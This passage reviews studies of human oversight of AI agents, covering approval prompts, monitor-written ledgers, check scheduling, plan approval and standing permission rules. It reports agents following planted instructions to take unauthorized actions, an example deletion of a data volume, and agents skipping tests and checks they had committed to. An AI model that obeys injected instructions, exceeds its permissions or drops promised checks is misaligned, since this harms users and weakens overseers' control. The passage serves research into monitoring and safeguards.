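The extra information takes time to read. The ledger raised the share of unsafe requests that people refused from 45.0 to 75.8 percent, but each decision took about 17 seconds longer than with the conventional prompt. If one request in a thousand is unsafe, the additional reading pays for itself only when the loss it might prevent is worth more than

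17 s / (0.001 × 0.31) ≈ 55,000 s,

or about 15 hours of the user's time. A company's only copy of its customer records is worth far more than that, but most file edits aren't.

### Who writes the summary

A ledger's reliability depends on the software that fills it in. In the study, a monitor does this by recording each tool call and tracking which files the agent made from which others. It doesn't use the agent's own account of its work, so an agent that has followed a planted instruction can't describe the result in the ledger as a harmless summary.

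In a separate test without participants, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. Each miss could be worse than no summary, because the user would see a reassuring statement that mentions no violation. Hossain and colleagues therefore link every statement to the recorded events behind it, though nobody knows yet how many users would open the links. They also call for a study that shows people deliberately wrong summaries.

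The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. Two small open-weight models had carried out unauthorized actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs with planted instructions. With the monitor blocking, those numbers fell to 6 and 7, while each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. These runs weren't the scenarios the volunteers judged, so the results can't establish exactly how much better the monitor is than a person. Still, they raise the question of why a user should have to approve an action the monitor has already identified as forbidden. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases the monitor can't settle, with a note on what evidence is missing.

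This would suit the deletion of volume 17. The cloud host could block the deletion if a rule protects volumes without a recent backup. If no rule applies, the prompt could show that a booking application wrote to the volume this morning and that the host holds no other copy. The user might not recognize the number 17 but would probably recognize the application. Such a record is also harder to fake than a volume's name.

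The method needs complete records. When the researchers withheld part of the event history, the monitor caught 64 percent of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86 percent. Blocking every uncertain case then reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77 percent. An agent that works across a mail account, a laptop and three cloud services may routinely leave similar gaps, because no single service records all of its actions.

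### When to ask

A good prompt can still come at the wrong time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for an option between having users confirm every step, which is tedious, and having them check only the finished result. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When the result was wrong, most of them reviewed the agent's steps from the beginning, found the first error, explained it, and waited for the agent to redo the rest.

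The researchers turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to ask. Suppose the user last found everything correct after step *i*, the next check comes after step *j*, and the agent gets step *k* right with probability *p*ₖ. The chance that the first error occurs at step *m* is then

*p*ᵢ₊₁ × … × *p*ₘ₋₁ × (1 − *p*ₘ).

The user has to inspect the steps up to *m*, correct the agent, and wait while it repeats steps *m* to *j*. The model adds up these times, weighted by their probabilities, and works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time. In one five-step example, the steps have success rates of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 percent. Once the first step is known to be correct, the best schedule checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. The longest gap between checks covers steps 4 and 5, where the agent is more reliable than in the first two steps.

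Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, intermediate checks cut the average time per task by 13.54 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds. They cut the time by about 29 percent when the error came early, since the agent would otherwise have built many more steps on top of it. They cut it by about 2 percent for errors in the middle, and made the task about 4.5 percent slower for late errors. Thirty-nine participants (81 percent) preferred the intermediate checks.

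These results depend on how often the agent fails. The model assumed that each step succeeds 87.5 to 93 percent of the time, so an unsupervised agent would finish only about a third of the tasks correctly. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. With a more reliable agent, the same model would schedule fewer checks and save less time.

Saving time also doesn't show that the checks prevent harm. In the model, the agent can fix every error by redoing the step, which takes seconds. But redoing the step doesn't help once an agent has emailed the raw invoices to the auditor. The checks also come after the steps they cover, so even a well-timed check after the deletion of volume 17 would only tell the user sooner that the records were gone. Although 83 percent of participants agreed that intermediate checks helped to prevent harmful errors, nothing in the simulation could cause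 real harm.

Zhou and colleagues recognize this. They propose adding money and risk to the model's costs and requiring a check for high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent is. That check would have to come before the action. Their schedule could still be useful for reversible steps, such as choosing items for a shopping cart, where correcting a mistake early saves the user a long repair.

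### Approving a whole plan

Another way to interrupt people less is to ask them to approve the agent's whole plan once, before work starts. A plan can show how the steps fit together, which a prompt for one command can't. Users also seem more willing to reject a plan than a single command. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans, though *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites an earlier system whose users approved 82 percent.

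Two experiments give reason for caution. In the larger one, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The experiment varied whether participants could edit the agent's plan before it ran and, separately, whether they could correct the agent at each step or let it run automatically.

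The plans for the three riskier tasks had flaws, but most participants trusted them anyway. Depending on the task and the group, only 3 to 27 percent of people trusted the plan as much as its quality warranted, and being able to edit the plan did not reliably change this. Editing did help with one flawed plan, which combined two actions in a single step and so caused the agent to skip a transaction. None of the people who had to accept that plan got the right result, compared with 10 to 13 percent of those who could edit it. But editing made the three correct plans slightly worse on average, perhaps because people couldn't tell which plans needed fixing.

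Approving a plan also can't catch a mistake the agent makes later. In one of the travel tasks, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. When the agent ran automatically, no more than 6 percent of participants got the right itinerary. When participants could correct each step, that share rose to only 22 to 23 percent.

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners before building a tool to make plans easier to question. Six described skimming plans or passing them through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the code later. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The tool, WAYPOINT, is an add-on for a code editor. It marks the assumptions in a plan, shows the evidence for each, and lists the checks the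 finished work must pass. Users can comment on any part or reject an assumption.

Sixteen people with software experience each planned one new feature with WAYPOINT and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Reviewing and revising took 18.0 minutes on average with WAYPOINT and 8.2 without it. The extra time was useful, since participants made 20 requests for tests or evidence with WAYPOINT, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode. With WAYPOINT, they were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan unsupervised (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38).

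WAYPOINT made people more ready to authorize the work, but they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. Their readiness could be a warning sign, or it could reflect reasonable confidence in a more complete plan. The quiz had only three questions, two of them about the existing code, so it could easily have missed an improvement in understanding.

After the sessions, the researchers had agents carry out all 32 plans. The agents followed 31 of 33 commitments that participants had added with WAYPOINT, and 11 of 18 added in the ordinary mode. Most of the broken commitments were planned tests and final checks that the agents skipped. All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the features' required behavior, but so did 16 that agents produced without a plan. WAYPOINT made the agents' work easier to audit, but the tests don't show that reviewing the plans led to better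 features.

Neither experiment included an agent that acted against the user's instructions after approval. In the invoice example, the user would approve a good plan before the agent had read the vendor's note. The plan protects the user in this case only if something outside the model keeps the agent to it, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

### Rules set in advance

Standing rules go further and let people decide before there is a plan at all. A user who settles in a quiet moment that the agent may never post in public shouldn't have to think about it again during a busy afternoon. The results of Yan's experiment with 113 people, however, went the other way. Its three designs stopped these shares of the overreach:

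| Design | Overreach stopped | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The user decides every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model allows some actions and passes on the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The user sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, the rules stopped 20.1 points less overreach than deciding every action did (95 percent interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They also stopped 14.5 points less than the model's review did, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

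The rules failed mainly because participants set most of them to "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and then mostly said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 at a prompt and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. "Never" rules blocked another 31.

"Ask" was a sensible precaution in some categories. A rule against all spending, for example, would have blocked the airport ride that the user needed. But both actions in the private-data category, reading bank transactions and reading private messages, were overreach. "Never" would have stopped them without blocking anything the user needed, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance what would come up, and probably wanted to be able to decide case by case.

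The reason people with rules approved more at the prompt is less clear. They approved 61 percent of the requests to buy an airport lounge pass, for example, while people who decided every action approved 32 percent. This could be partly because the most cautious people chose "never" and so didn't see the prompt. That can't explain the whole difference, because the totals count those automatic blocks as successes and the rules group still did worse. People may have felt that their rules were already protecting them, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons. Another weakness of the study is that recruitment for the rules group continued after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar when Yan analyzed only the people who joined before then.

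Rules also saved less effort than the number of prompts suggests. Participants with rules spent 129 seconds on decisions, including the time to set up the rules, compared with 142 seconds for those who answered every prompt. This difference could be due to chance. Because setup happens only once, the savings would grow over a longer period.

Yan suggests that the interface show people examples of what "ask" will send back for approval, and offer narrower rules based on their answers. Someone who keeps approving messages to the same colleague could allow those and still get a prompt for new recipients. This would make the rules more like Progent's, which can limit a tool to one recipient. Basing rules on past answers would also carry people's mistakes forward, because the interface would offer to allow all lounge passes if a user had carelessly approved five.

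### Why the coding testers caught so few

People in these studies refused between a third and three-quarters of the unwanted actions they saw, while Anthropic's coding testers refused 13.6 percent. Better prompts can't be the whole reason for the difference, because volunteers who saw Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt still refused 45.0 percent.

The task probably matters. Hossain's volunteers and Yan's participants only had to judge requests about familiar things such as emails and purchases, while the testers had to finish coding work and work out what a shell command would do.

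The number of prompts explains less. Participants in the other studies answered at most 18 prompts, but the testers refused few dangerous commands even early in a session.

The share of harmful requests could explain much of the difference between Hossain's volunteers and the testers. Half of Hossain's requests were malicious, so a volunteer would soon have noticed that many should be refused. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and people who expect nearly every request to be harmless need much stronger evidence before they refuse one.

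The *d*′ measure gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose someone can tell unsafe requests from harmless ones as well as the volunteers with the conventional prompt (*d*′ = 1.26), but refuses only 1 percent of harmless requests instead of 8.3 percent. Under the model's usual assumptions, that person would refuse about 14 percent of the unsafe ones, which is very close to the testers' rate. The close match is partly luck, because the 1 percent is an assumption: Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands its testers refused. At 3 percent, the figure would be 27 percent. Still, the testers may have been as good as the volunteers at recognizing unsafe requests, and only much less ready to refuse them.

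The same calculation for the ledger (*d*′ = 1.77) gives about 29 percent. If that is right, a better prompt could double the number of dangerous actions that people stop in ordinary work, but they would still approve about seven out of ten. The estimate also assumes that people keep reading the fuller prompt after fifty harmless requests, which none of these studies tested.

Approval during a task places a heavy burden on the user, as Wang and colleagues say, but these results cast doubt on their claim that it is also a strong guarantee.

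### What a decisive study would measure

The field trial proposed earlier would vary how often an agent asks for confirmation. To test whether better prompts help, researchers would also need to vary what the prompt shows, and to study people who are doing their own work and seldom see a harmful request. Hossain and colleagues also recommend varying how common violations are. Researchers could randomly assign each user a conventional prompt, a full log or a ledger, and make one in ten planted requests dangerous for some users and one in several hundred for others. If the ledger's advantage disappeared at the lower rate, we could infer little about everyday use from the 24.2 percent figure.

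The trial would need far more people than the existing experiments. It would take about 460 people per design, with one dangerous request each, to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between unsafe approval rates of 32.5 percent and 24.2 percent. Hossain and colleagues had 20 people per design.

The study should also measure refusals of harmless requests, since a prompt that frightens people into refusing everything would otherwise appear to work well. Some of the planted requests should resemble the invoice example, in which the problem is visible only in the history. Others should come with an incorrect summary, to test whether people check it. The main outcome should be whether a harmful action would have gone through in the end, because a user may refuse a request and then approve the agent's next attempt, or switch the prompts off in the second week.

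Testing Mitchell and colleagues' central claim would take longer. The researchers would have to test how well people recognize dangerous commands without an agent or a summary, both before they start supervising and six months later. They would also have to compare them with similar people who had kept doing the work by hand. If the supervisors had become worse at recognizing dangerous commands, even a prompt that worked well in the first month might not keep working.
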